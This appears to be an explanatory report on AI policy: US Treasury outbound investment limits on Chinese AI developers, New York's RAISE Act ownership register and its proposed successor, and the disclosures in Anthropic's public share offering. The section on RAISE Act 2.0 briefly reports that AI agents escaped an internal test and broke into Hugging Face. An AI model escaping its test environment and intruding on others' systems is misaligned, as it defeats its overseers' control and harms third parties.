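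The rule applies to investments in companies that are linked to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and work on AI, semiconductors or quantum technology. A company is linked to China if it is incorporated there, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is at least half owned by Chinese citizens, companies or the state. The rule covers purchases of shares or instruments that can convert into shares, joint ventures, new operations in China, and loans that carry a share of the profits or a right to appoint directors.

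The main test for AI developers is training compute. If a developer's model took more than 10^23 operations to train, the investor may go ahead but must notify the Treasury. The rule prohibits the investment if training took more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Americans may not invest in a Chinese developer that intends a system for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, however little computing power the system took. They must give notice if the system is for cybersecurity, digital forensics or controlling robots. A deal that would otherwise need only a notice is also illegal if the target is on certain government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

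DeepSeek-V3, the base of the Chinese model that unsettled stock markets in January 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token of training text. That is above the notice limit of 10^23 but below the ban's limit of 10^25, so on compute alone, an American could have invested in DeepSeek, one of the best developers in China, by filing a notice. DeepSeek put the cost of chip time for the run at about $5.6 million. At that rate, a run at the ban's limit would cost about $17 million and one at the notice limit about $170,000, which is low enough that the notice requirement covers almost any serious developer of language models.

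### What the investor tells the Treasury

The investor must file a notice within 30 days of the deal's completion. The notice names the Chinese company, its ultimate owner and its managers, and gives the price, the stake, any board seats and any right to invest more. The investor also explains the commercial reason for the deal and describes the activity that brings the deal under the rule. A senior officer must certify that the notice is accurate, and a false statement is a crime. Venture funds do not report the developer's name or the rights that came with the investment on Form PF.

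The rule does not expressly require an investor's notice to state how many operations were used to train a model. An investor in a chip company must state the generation of manufacturing technology, but an investor in an AI developer could write only that a model exceeded 10^23 operations. The Treasury can ask for the figure later, and the investor must keep its research on the deal for ten years. The Treasury may send no reply beyond an automatic acknowledgement. It keeps the notices confidential but can share them with Congress and allied governments.

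### A venture fund asks about training compute

Suppose a Californian venture fund agrees to pay $60 million for 5% of a model developer in Hangzhou. Before completing the deal, the fund has to find out whether the developer exceeds the limits. The Treasury will judge the fund by what it knew or could have learned through "a reasonable and diligent inquiry".

The fund should ask how many computing operations the developer used to train each model, including any later training, and how it counted them. It should also ask what data the developer trained the models on, who the customers are, and whether the developer modified another company's model or runs it unchanged. The fund should ask about planned training runs too, because under the rule an investor "knows" a fact if it is aware that the fact is highly likely to occur.

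| What the fund learns | What it must do |
|---|---|
| The largest model took 5 × 10^22 operations and answers shoppers' questions | Nothing |
| The largest model took 3 × 10^24 operations | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completion |
| A model took 3 × 10^24 operations, mostly on DNA and protein data | Abandon the deal |
| The largest model took 2 × 10^25 operations | Abandon the deal |
| A model took 5 × 10^22 operations and is intended for mass surveillance | Abandon the deal |

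If the developer refuses to give a figure, the fund may still be able to invest, but the Treasury counts refusals and evasive answers among the warning signs it weighs against an investor. The fund could estimate the compute from what the developer has published about the model, search commercial databases, and ask for a contractual promise that no model exceeds 10^25 operations. If all the evidence points to about 10^24, the fund can invest and file a notice explaining what it could not find out and how it tried. If the evidence is also consistent with 10^25 or more, the fund would be wise not to invest.

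If the fund invests and later discovers that the true figure was 2 × 10^25, it has 30 days to tell the Treasury. The Treasury may still decide that a diligent investor would have found out in time. It could then make the fund sell its shares and fine it up to $120 million, twice the value of the deal. For very small deals, the maximum fine is $250,000, adjusted for inflation. The Treasury takes voluntary disclosures into account, but may not count a notice that the fund already had to file. Wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. A fund that inquired properly and was deceived appears to have broken no rule and could presumably keep its shares.

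The fund's duty to inquire ends with the deal. Afterwards the fund must report what it learns but does not have to keep asking. Coverage also depends on the developer's situation when the fund invested. If a small developer uses the $60 million to train a much larger model that nobody had planned at the time, the fund seems to have nothing to report until it invests again.

### Fund investors and other exceptions

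A pension fund that invests in an American venture fund does not have to report the venture fund's Chinese deals, because the venture fund does so itself. A pension fund that invests in a foreign-managed fund may have to file if it knows when it commits its money that the foreign-managed fund will probably invest in Chinese AI, chips or quantum technology, and that fund then makes a deal of a kind the rule covers. The pension fund is exempt if it has committed no more than $2 million or has a binding promise that its money will not be used for such deals.

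A fund manager can easily make such a promise and still invest in Chinese AI. Suppose a manager in Singapore raises $200 million from American pension funds, to which it makes the promise, and $300 million from other investors. It can buy into a Chinese developer with the $300 million and use the American money for everything else. No American has to report, although the American commitments made the fund larger and left more of the other money free for China. US citizens who work for the manager may not direct a prohibited deal, but under the present rule they can recuse themselves and let their colleagues approve it.

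Investors can also buy publicly traded shares without reporting if they get only the ordinary rights of a minority shareholder. The Treasury issued further guidance on this exception in December 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *New guidance on OISP's publicly traded securities exception and the COINS Act* (2026). The exception became more important in January 2026, when two large Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong.

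### Convertible notes, loans and relocated companies

The rule covers notes that convert into shares, and an investor has to assess the deal both when it buys the note and when it converts it. The rule does not cover ordinary loans. An American credit fund could lend a Chinese developer $500 million at a fixed rate to pay for computing, take the developer's shares as collateral and report nothing unless it seized them. The rule is mainly meant to address the help that comes with ownership, and a lender gives less of that help, but a $500 million loan would buy as many chips as a $500 million purchase of shares.

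The Treasury has a harder time dealing with companies that move out of China. If a developer is incorporated and headquartered elsewhere, the ownership test may be the only part of the rule that can still cover it. A company whose Chinese founders own 55% of the shares is still covered. If it issues new shares to foreign investors until the founders hold 45% of the shares and votes, and they control less than half of the board, it probably is not. The rule forbids evasion, but a company can have good commercial reasons to move.

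The best-known case is Manus, a start-up whose software agent carries out tasks on a computer. In May 2025, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury was reviewing a $75 million investment in Manus led by Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, and had asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says the Treasury struggled to justify the review after Manus moved to Singapore.

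Training compute may not have settled the matter either. Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Under the rule, a company that uses someone else's model counts as a developer only if it does something like substantively modifying that model. Manus had adapted some open Chinese models, so a lawyer could have argued that it was a developer or that it wasn't.

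### About 100 notices in 21 months

By October 2026, the U.S. Treasury had received about 100 notifications from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks, individual investors and entrepreneurs, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). The figure combines AI and semiconductor notifications, so it does not show how many investors filed because of a training run.

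The count also can't be turned into a compliance rate, because five notices a month could mean that Americans now make few such deals or that many go unreported. The Treasury says it has been monitoring unreported or potentially prohibited investments, so it seems to suspect some gaps in compliance. It does not appear to have announced any penalty or the outcome of the Manus review.

That review is the clearest public sign of the rule in use. It probably did not begin with a notification, since the Treasury was asking whether the rule applied. In Congress, Representative Andy Barr cited the investment as a reason for a bill to cover more AI models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Admin Continues to Study Outbound Investment Bill, Official Says* (2025).

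### The COINS Act and a proposed ban

The programme rested on an executive order until December 18, 2025, when the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act gave it a statutory basis. The Act's provisions last seven years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China*. Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025) explains that the Act extended the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and to Venezuela while Nicolás Maduro's government lasted. The Act also added supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies.

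The Act requires the Treasury to set up a process for investors to ask in confidence whether a planned deal is prohibited, according to Latham & Watkins. This would help a fund whose target refuses to answer questions. The Treasury must also send Congress an annual report that lists the notifications. In November 2025, a group of senators had to write to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to ask how the programme was being run (Senate Banking Committee, 2025).

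The Treasury has until March 13, 2027 to issue final regulations. It published its proposal on October 22, 2026 and is taking comments until December 7. The proposal would not apply to past deals, and the current rule stays in force in the meantime, according to *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026).

The proposal would abolish the compute limits. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains that Americans could not invest in a Chinese company that develops any "super intelligence system", the Trump administration's term for an AI system. Rhodium Group says the Treasury dropped the limits because AI is advancing too fast for any single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The example of DeepSeek supports that view. The US-China Business Council (2024) had also wanted the limits to keep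 pace with the technology, but so that they would cover only the most advanced systems.

Several proposed changes address gaps in the current rule. The restrictions would cover any company that a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, regardless of who owns its shares. They would also cover any company whose main business activities are in China, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. American executives at foreign firms would have to notify the Treasury personally of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. According to *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026), the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would still exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. Ryan Majerus, a former trade official quoted in the article, expects the eventual changes to be "more enforcement-minded".

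A flat ban would be easier to apply, because a fund can usually tell whether a company develops AI without needing a figure that the company could withhold. It would also be very broad. Rhodium Group reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, autonomous vehicles and drones. European and other foreign investors could still back the same companies.

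The ban would also end most of the reporting on AI. Investors would have no reason to ask a Chinese developer about its training compute, and hardly any lawful AI deals would still require a notice. Many chip investments would, so the annual list for Congress would probably consist mostly of those. The Treasury would learn about American money in Chinese AI mainly from exemption requests, reports from investors who discovered a violation after the deal, and its own investigations.

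## New York's register of frontier AI developers

From January 1, 2027, the largest AI developers will have to tell New York State who owns them before they can lawfully develop or run a frontier model there. Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law sets this requirement. The section is part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which mostly deals with safety plans and accidents.

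The legislature passed the first version of the law in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. Hochul had objected that it imposed duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, signed on March 27, 2026, borrows much of its wording from a California law. It is enforced partly by DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

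### What a developer files

Section 1428 applies to large frontier developers, defined as frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires each of these companies to have a current disclosure statement on file and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement lists the company's trading names, main address, New York offices, owners and three contacts.

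A privately held company lists everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years, while a publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model transfers or the reported information changes materially. A new 5% owner would presumably count as a material change, but the section does not define the term or set a deadline in days.

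If a company fails to file, or fails to correct false information, the office can fine it $1,000 a day after a hearing. A year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The state attorney general can seek more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) interprets those larger penalties as also covering a missing disclosure statement. The section does not expressly empower the office to reject a developer because of who owns it.

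### Why listed companies report so much less

A list of 50% owners can include at most two separate holders, and for a typical listed company it will be empty. The large gap between the two thresholds makes sense only because federal law already requires big shareholders of listed companies to identify themselves.

Anyone who gains the power to vote or sell more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must report it to the SEC, which posts the report online. An investor who may seek influence files Schedule 13D within five business days. The investor must state where the money came from and what they plan to do, and an investor that is a company must also name the people who control it. Passive investors can file a shorter form, Schedule 13G. Someone who already held the stake when the company listed generally has until 45 days after the end of that quarter to file.

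For most publicly traded developers, these filings contain nearly everything that New York leaves out, and the public can read them for free. They also help because section 1428 leaves open whether an "interest" means shares or votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta but owns a far smaller share of its stock, and Meta's federal filings give both figures.

The federal filings cover only the listed company's own shares, so they would not reveal a sovereign wealth fund that owned 15% of a listed company's AI subsidiary. New York's rule might not reveal it either. The subsidiary is private, which points to the 5% list, but its parent is publicly traded, which points to the 50% list, and the section has no rule for which prevails. A developer listed only in Hong Kong would be outside the federal rule, though Hong Kong has its own 5% disclosure rule.

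The disclosure rules also miss some former owners. An investor who sold all their shares before a company listed never has to file with the SEC, and New York requires a five-year ownership history only from private companies. Anthropic listed its shares six weeks before the law takes effect, so it will probably never have to give New York that history.

### What the list shows when investors pool their money

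The Act does not define beneficial ownership. Company registries use the term for a human being, but federal securities law uses it for whoever can vote or sell the shares. New York's list covers "persons or entities", so the term might simply mean whoever is named on the developer's share register. The definition matters a great deal when investors buy through SPVs.

| Holding | Names on the share register | Those who can vote or sell the shares | Those who ultimately own them |
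|---|---|---|---|
| An SPV owns 6% for 300 small investors | The SPV | The SPV and its organiser | Nobody |
| One organiser runs three such SPVs, each with 2% | Nobody | The organiser | Nobody |
| An investor owns 3% directly and half of an SPV that owns 4.8% | Nobody | Nobody, unless the investor directs the SPV | The investor, with 5.4% |

The Act's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert, so the office could treat the three SPVs in the second row as one owner. The definition also refers to "any other nongovernmental organization", so a foreign government ministry that holds shares directly may not be a person. It would probably still count as an entity for the list of current owners, but the list of former owners covers only "persons".

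None of the three readings would give the state the names of the 300 investors. The office may be able to obtain more information through its own form, because section 1428 requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". For instance, it could require a developer to name each SPV's organiser and anyone who supplied more than a tenth of the SPV's money. The developer might not know these names, but it could refuse to sell shares to an SPV that would not disclose them.

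The 5% threshold also fits poorly with the $500 million revenue test. It reveals the most about young companies, where a modest investment buys a 5% stake, but the revenue test excludes most of them.

### Three ways to decide who must register

New York lawmakers have used or proposed three financial tests to identify the most important developers. Each applies alongside a test of computing power, set at 10^26 operations in the first two versions.

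The version passed in June 2025 set thresholds based on compute cost. According to JD Supra, a frontier model was one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. A model trained to imitate a frontier model (distillation) also counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. According to Mondaq, a large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models.

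The rewrite replaced the cost test with the $500 million revenue test and dropped the distillation clause. A bill introduced in October 2026, known as RAISE Act 2.0, would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), this definition is meant to close a potential gap for well-funded companies that have not yet released a product.

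A hypothetical independent laboratory has raised $4 billion and sells nothing. It spends $250 million on staff and small experiments in 2027. In 2028 it spends $650 million, including $340 million to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The $340 million is roughly what that training would cost at the price DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. In 2029 the laboratory spends $1.2 billion.

| Test | When it would cover the laboratory |
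|---|---|
| Over $100 million in compute costs | 2028, once it has trained the large model |
| Over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Never, while it sells nothing |
| Over $1 billion in development spending over three years | Early 2029, if all its spending counts |

Under the enacted law, this laboratory would never have to name its owners, publish a safety framework or send the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. As a frontier developer, it would still have to report serious safety incidents and publish a basic report on a model before releasing it. But according to the text published by the New York State Senate, the Act's penalties for breaking those duties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general could not fine the laboratory under the Act for concealing an incident.

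The revenue test is practical because revenue is a standard accounting figure that auditors check, and a company with $500 million of it is hard to overlook. Counting affiliates' revenue also prevents a large company from avoiding the test by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales. But minority investors' revenue does not count if none of them controls the developer, as when three technology companies each own 30% of a laboratory.

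The compute-cost test would have covered the laboratory earliest, but prices make it hard to apply. A developer that owns its chips receives no bill for a training run, and a cloud company may sell computing cheaply to a developer in which it has invested. A workable rule would have to set a standard price. Computing also tends to get cheaper. At DeepSeek's price, 10^26 operations cost about $170 million. If that price halved, a developer could pass the computing threshold for about $85 million and stay under the cost threshold.

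A spending test counts salaries and failed experiments as well as the final training run, so it better reflects the scale of a company's work. It would still have covered this laboratory only after its first large model was finished. Spending is also harder for outsiders to check, so the state would largely depend on a private company to report itself, although a Form D showing that the company had raised $4 billion would give the state good reason to ask.

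### What RAISE Act 2.0 would add

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced the new bill, S10731, citing recent incidents involving AI systems. In July 2026, AI agents had escaped an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Developers would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, including whether they use models to speed up the development of later ones. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* adds that the reports would also cover computing resources and that developers would have to assess risks every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to tell the state about a significant increase in a model's risk or in the automation of research.

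The reports on automation would be new and possibly valuable, since a company whose models do most of its research could advance much faster than its released products suggest. But automation has no standard measure. A company might report that AI writes 90% of its code while people still choose nearly every experiment. Unless the state prescribed a measure, it could track a company's automation over time but would struggle to compare companies.

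The bill would also have the state license independent examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Gounardes had proposed third-party verification in an earlier bill in May, which barred a developer's affiliates from serving as verifiers (New York State Senate, 2026). Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that much of what regulators and the public know comes from voluntary disclosure or from employees who speak up, sometimes sacrificing their careers. Snyder said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

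DIGIT's power over computing is probably the most contentious. DIGIT could limit the computing resources a developer uses for training and automated research when this is necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. To set such a limit, it would need to know how much computing the developer has and how the developer is using it, so the quarterly figures would matter far more than they do in a law that only collects information. Much of the hardware is in other states, and a developer would very likely challenge New York's authority over it in court. The attorney general could also ask a court to halt dangerous activities or restrict a model's use in New York.

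Penalties would rise to as much as $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A company could treat a fine of $1,000 a day as a minor cost of staying silent, but not fines this large.

The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, so the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January. Hochul has not been reported as endorsing it, but she plans to make AI regulation a key topic of the annual State of the State address, according to Wilson's *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (2026).

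### California, Illinois and the question of who checks

California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as New York's and requires the same safety frameworks and model reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It has no ownership list. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, though A&O Shearman notes that the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York gives them 72 hours.

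In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, whose main work is disaster response. Jones Walker contrasts that office with New York's financial regulator, which has a reputation for enforcing cybersecurity rules aggressively. Neither state requires an outside audit. Before passing the bill, California's legislators removed a plan for audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

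*Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks what they say. It says California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also counts the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the system for years. The writers know the subject closely, but some have a stake in it. Since working on the study, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, while a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

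Illinois has gone further than New York on checking developers. Its law, SB 315, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They may help New York judge whether licensed examiners would be worthwhile. John Bailey, who compares the three states in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

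Congress could override much of this. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). It would replace those laws with federal duties that use the same $500 million revenue test (Roll Call, 2026). The pair later introduced part of the draft as a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would let Washington block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). New York could argue that an ownership list concerns companies rather than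 the development of models, but that argument might well fail because section 1428 makes the list a condition of developing a model.

### The first weeks of registration

DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. Two days later, the state had not named any company that had registered, and the portal was behind a login, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). No list of registrants appears to have come out since. Companies have until January 1 to register, so it is too early to calculate a compliance rate. The calculation should be unusually easy after that, because few companies have both trained a model of this size and earned $500 million in a year, and most are well known.

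New York is only now hiring the staff who will read the filings. DIGIT hired its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the Act. The unit is led by Cristy Phillips and was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

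The public will be able to read the list of companies that have filed ownership statements, as well as developers' safety frameworks and model reports, which can be redacted to protect trade secrets and security. The Act exempts incident reports from the state's freedom of information law, even after the office passes them to another agency. It also exempts large developers' reports, normally sent every three months, on the risks of using their own models internally. From 2028 the office will publish an annual report for the governor and legislature, with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. Because so few companies will be reporting, the office may have to leave out a good deal to keep those companies anonymous.

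The Act does not include the ownership lists among the exempt reports, but it does not clearly require their publication either. It requires DIGIT to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. That exception would be unnecessary if DIGIT were meant to publish only company names, so it could decide to post the owners as well. If it does not, a journalist could request the ownership lists, and the developer could object that they are trade secrets or that disclosure would invade an investor's privacy.

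## What Anthropic's stock market listing made public

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a listed company in November 2026. Its listing makes it possible to compare directly what outsiders knew about a large AI developer while it was private with what securities law then required it to disclose.

Form S-1, the registration statement for a public share sale, is mostly a prospectus for investors. SEC staff can ask for more information, and the company cannot complete the sale until the SEC declares the statement effective. Investors can sue over a material error or omission, so the company, its directors and its banks have good reason to check the figures. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on June 1. Its *Form S-1* (2026) became public on October 26, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter results. The SEC declared the statement effective on November 18, the day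 Anthropic set the price at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026).

### Sales were known, costs were not

Earlier public figures for Anthropic's sales were nearly right. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a mock prospectus compiled from press reports and company announcements, put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion; the filed accounts imply $4.7 billion. In May, Anthropic had said its sales were running at $47 billion a year, and its second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion is equivalent to $46 billion a year.

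The costs were much less clear. As late as September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted that no public document contained audited figures for growth and margins. The filings show an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts, and $2.0 billion on matching employees' charitable donations with shares.

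Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) attributes $94.3 billion of this to convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar contracts. The value of the shares Anthropic owed these investors rose with its valuation. Accounting rules count that rise as a loss although no cash leaves the company, so a leak of the $104 billion figure alone would have been badly misleading.

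### Owners who are also suppliers

Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.7%, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Court papers had already put Google's share at about 14%, but Amazon's share was not known. In June, Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) reported that the terms on which Amazon's notes converted into shares were still undisclosed. The conversion price turned out to be about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, and Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted all its notes.

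Ownership is a poor guide to control at Anthropic, which has five classes of shares. Its seven founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with no financial stake, can appoint a majority of the board. Suppliers such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes but generally become voting shares when sold to an outsider. The federal rule on reporting stakes above 5% covers only voting shares, so Amazon and Google may not have to report these holdings under it. However, both are listed companies and will probably mention stakes of this size in their own accounts.

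Seven of Anthropic's chip and cloud suppliers also committed $26 billion to non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to Technopolis News. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners took the rest. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales, so its suppliers provided more than a fifth of the money. Google's purchase also halved the $20 billion in further financing that Anthropic could request from it, so adding the purchase to the original $20 billion would overstate Google's support.

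*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a $42 billion lending agreement with Broadcom that is also among the contracts filed with the prospectus. Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom and can pay the rent with notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way and repaid nothing for four years, it would owe about $1.43 billion. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest, which would bring the debt to about $1.67 billion. A financial stability official would want to know that Broadcom is financing its own customer's rent, and on what terms.

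Anthropic blacked out large parts of these contracts. SEC rules let a company remove terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material. The removed terms include chip prices, several conversion prices and the revenue targets that Anthropic must meet to receive some of Google's money.

The filing is less helpful on foreign influence. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, had already publicly named many of the investors in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May, including GIC itself, the Singaporean state investor Temasek, and MGX of Abu Dhabi. Besides directors, executives and any selling shareholders, a prospectus has to list only holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. As with New York's 5% threshold, a foreign state could have invested billions without appearing on the list.

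### $895 billion of computing

The size of Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing was the largest surprise. Before the filing, the investment firm InterCapital had counted at least $145 billion of disclosed commitments, and AllMind had counted more than $180 billion. The amended filing put the total at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure.

Part of the gap reflects new contracts. Anthropic's commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings. But outsiders had also missed existing deals, because they had to find Anthropic's purchases in other companies' documents. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found one contract for $1.25 billion a month in the prospectus of SpaceX, which rents data centre capacity to Anthropic. A deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reported at $6.8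 billion, appeared in a CoreWeave press release but not in any of its SEC filings.

The first version of the prospectus left the total blank, and journalists who read it on the same day reported very different headline figures. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gave $417 billion for future leases, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $567 billion, and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gave as much as $750 billion. The figures differed because they counted different combinations of leases and cloud contracts. A standard table of commitments would have prevented this confusion.

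The commitments also differ in how firmly they bind Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum payments that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity: $44.9 billion to Microsoft, $110.0 billion to Amazon and the full $121.3 billion commitment to Google. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or that someone has a right to cancel. Either side can end the SpaceX contracts, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, on 90 days' notice. A lender to one of Anthropic's landlords needs to know these terms more than the total.

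Ordinary measures of investment would have left out nearly all of this. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year but had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun.

The figures for past spending are harder to interpret. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. But *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner 2026) puts all computing and infrastructure at 55% of revenue, or about $9.0 billion, so the $9.7 billion may be the entire research budget, including salaries. Either way, serving customers took less than half of the computing.

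### What investors learned about the models

The prospectus added less about Anthropic's models, because the company had already published much of that information. Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code in September, a figure that made headlines such as Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). But *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported that in June the company had already put the share above 80%. In September it had also said that Claude led about a quarter of the work on its next models.

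In its amended filing, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet a threshold in its own safety framework for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", beyond which extra precautions apply. A safety regulator would want to see this warning. Anthropic gave it under a law that protects shareholders, so reporting to investors can produce some information about safety.

Most of the risk section is more general. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports Anthropic's warnings that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with its software agents, and that it is unclear when an agent's actions legally bind the organisation using it. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports a further warning that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. A company has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of, because investors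 find it harder to sue over a danger they were told about. The company does not have to estimate how likely each risk is or publish its test results.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks the filing plays down the danger. He finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the problem of making AI systems behave as intended mostly as an ordinary business matter. Yet by his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

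### What the prospectus left out

The prospectus does not appear to give the size, dates or location of any training run. Spending figures are a poor substitute for these details. If serving customers cost $2.4 billion out of $9.0 billion, about $6.6 billion was left for everything else, mainly research. At the price DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, that would pay for 39 runs of 10^26 operations, one run 39 times as large, or thousands of small experiments.

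Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a project on AI disclosure, identified other gaps in early November. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but the filing does not show how much it earns through each marketplace or how much it currently pays each company. At that point Anthropic had also not filed its contracts to buy computing power from the three companies, although SEC rules generally require a company to file contracts on which it substantially depends.

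Anthropic also left out how many tokens its models process. A token is a small piece of text or other data, and most of the company's usage-based sales are billed by the token. The SEC requires oil and gas producers to report how much they extract, the average price and the average cost, using common definitions. Strauss and O'Reilly want AI developers to report comparable figures for tokens, along with how much of their contracted computing capacity has arrived and is in use. The capacity figure would help safety regulators as well as investors, since a developer cannot start a very large run on chips that have not been delivered.

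The SEC let the registration take effect 15 days after this criticism appeared. It is not yet clear whether SEC staff had asked for any of the missing figures, because the agency waits at least 20 business days after a review to publish its correspondence with a company.
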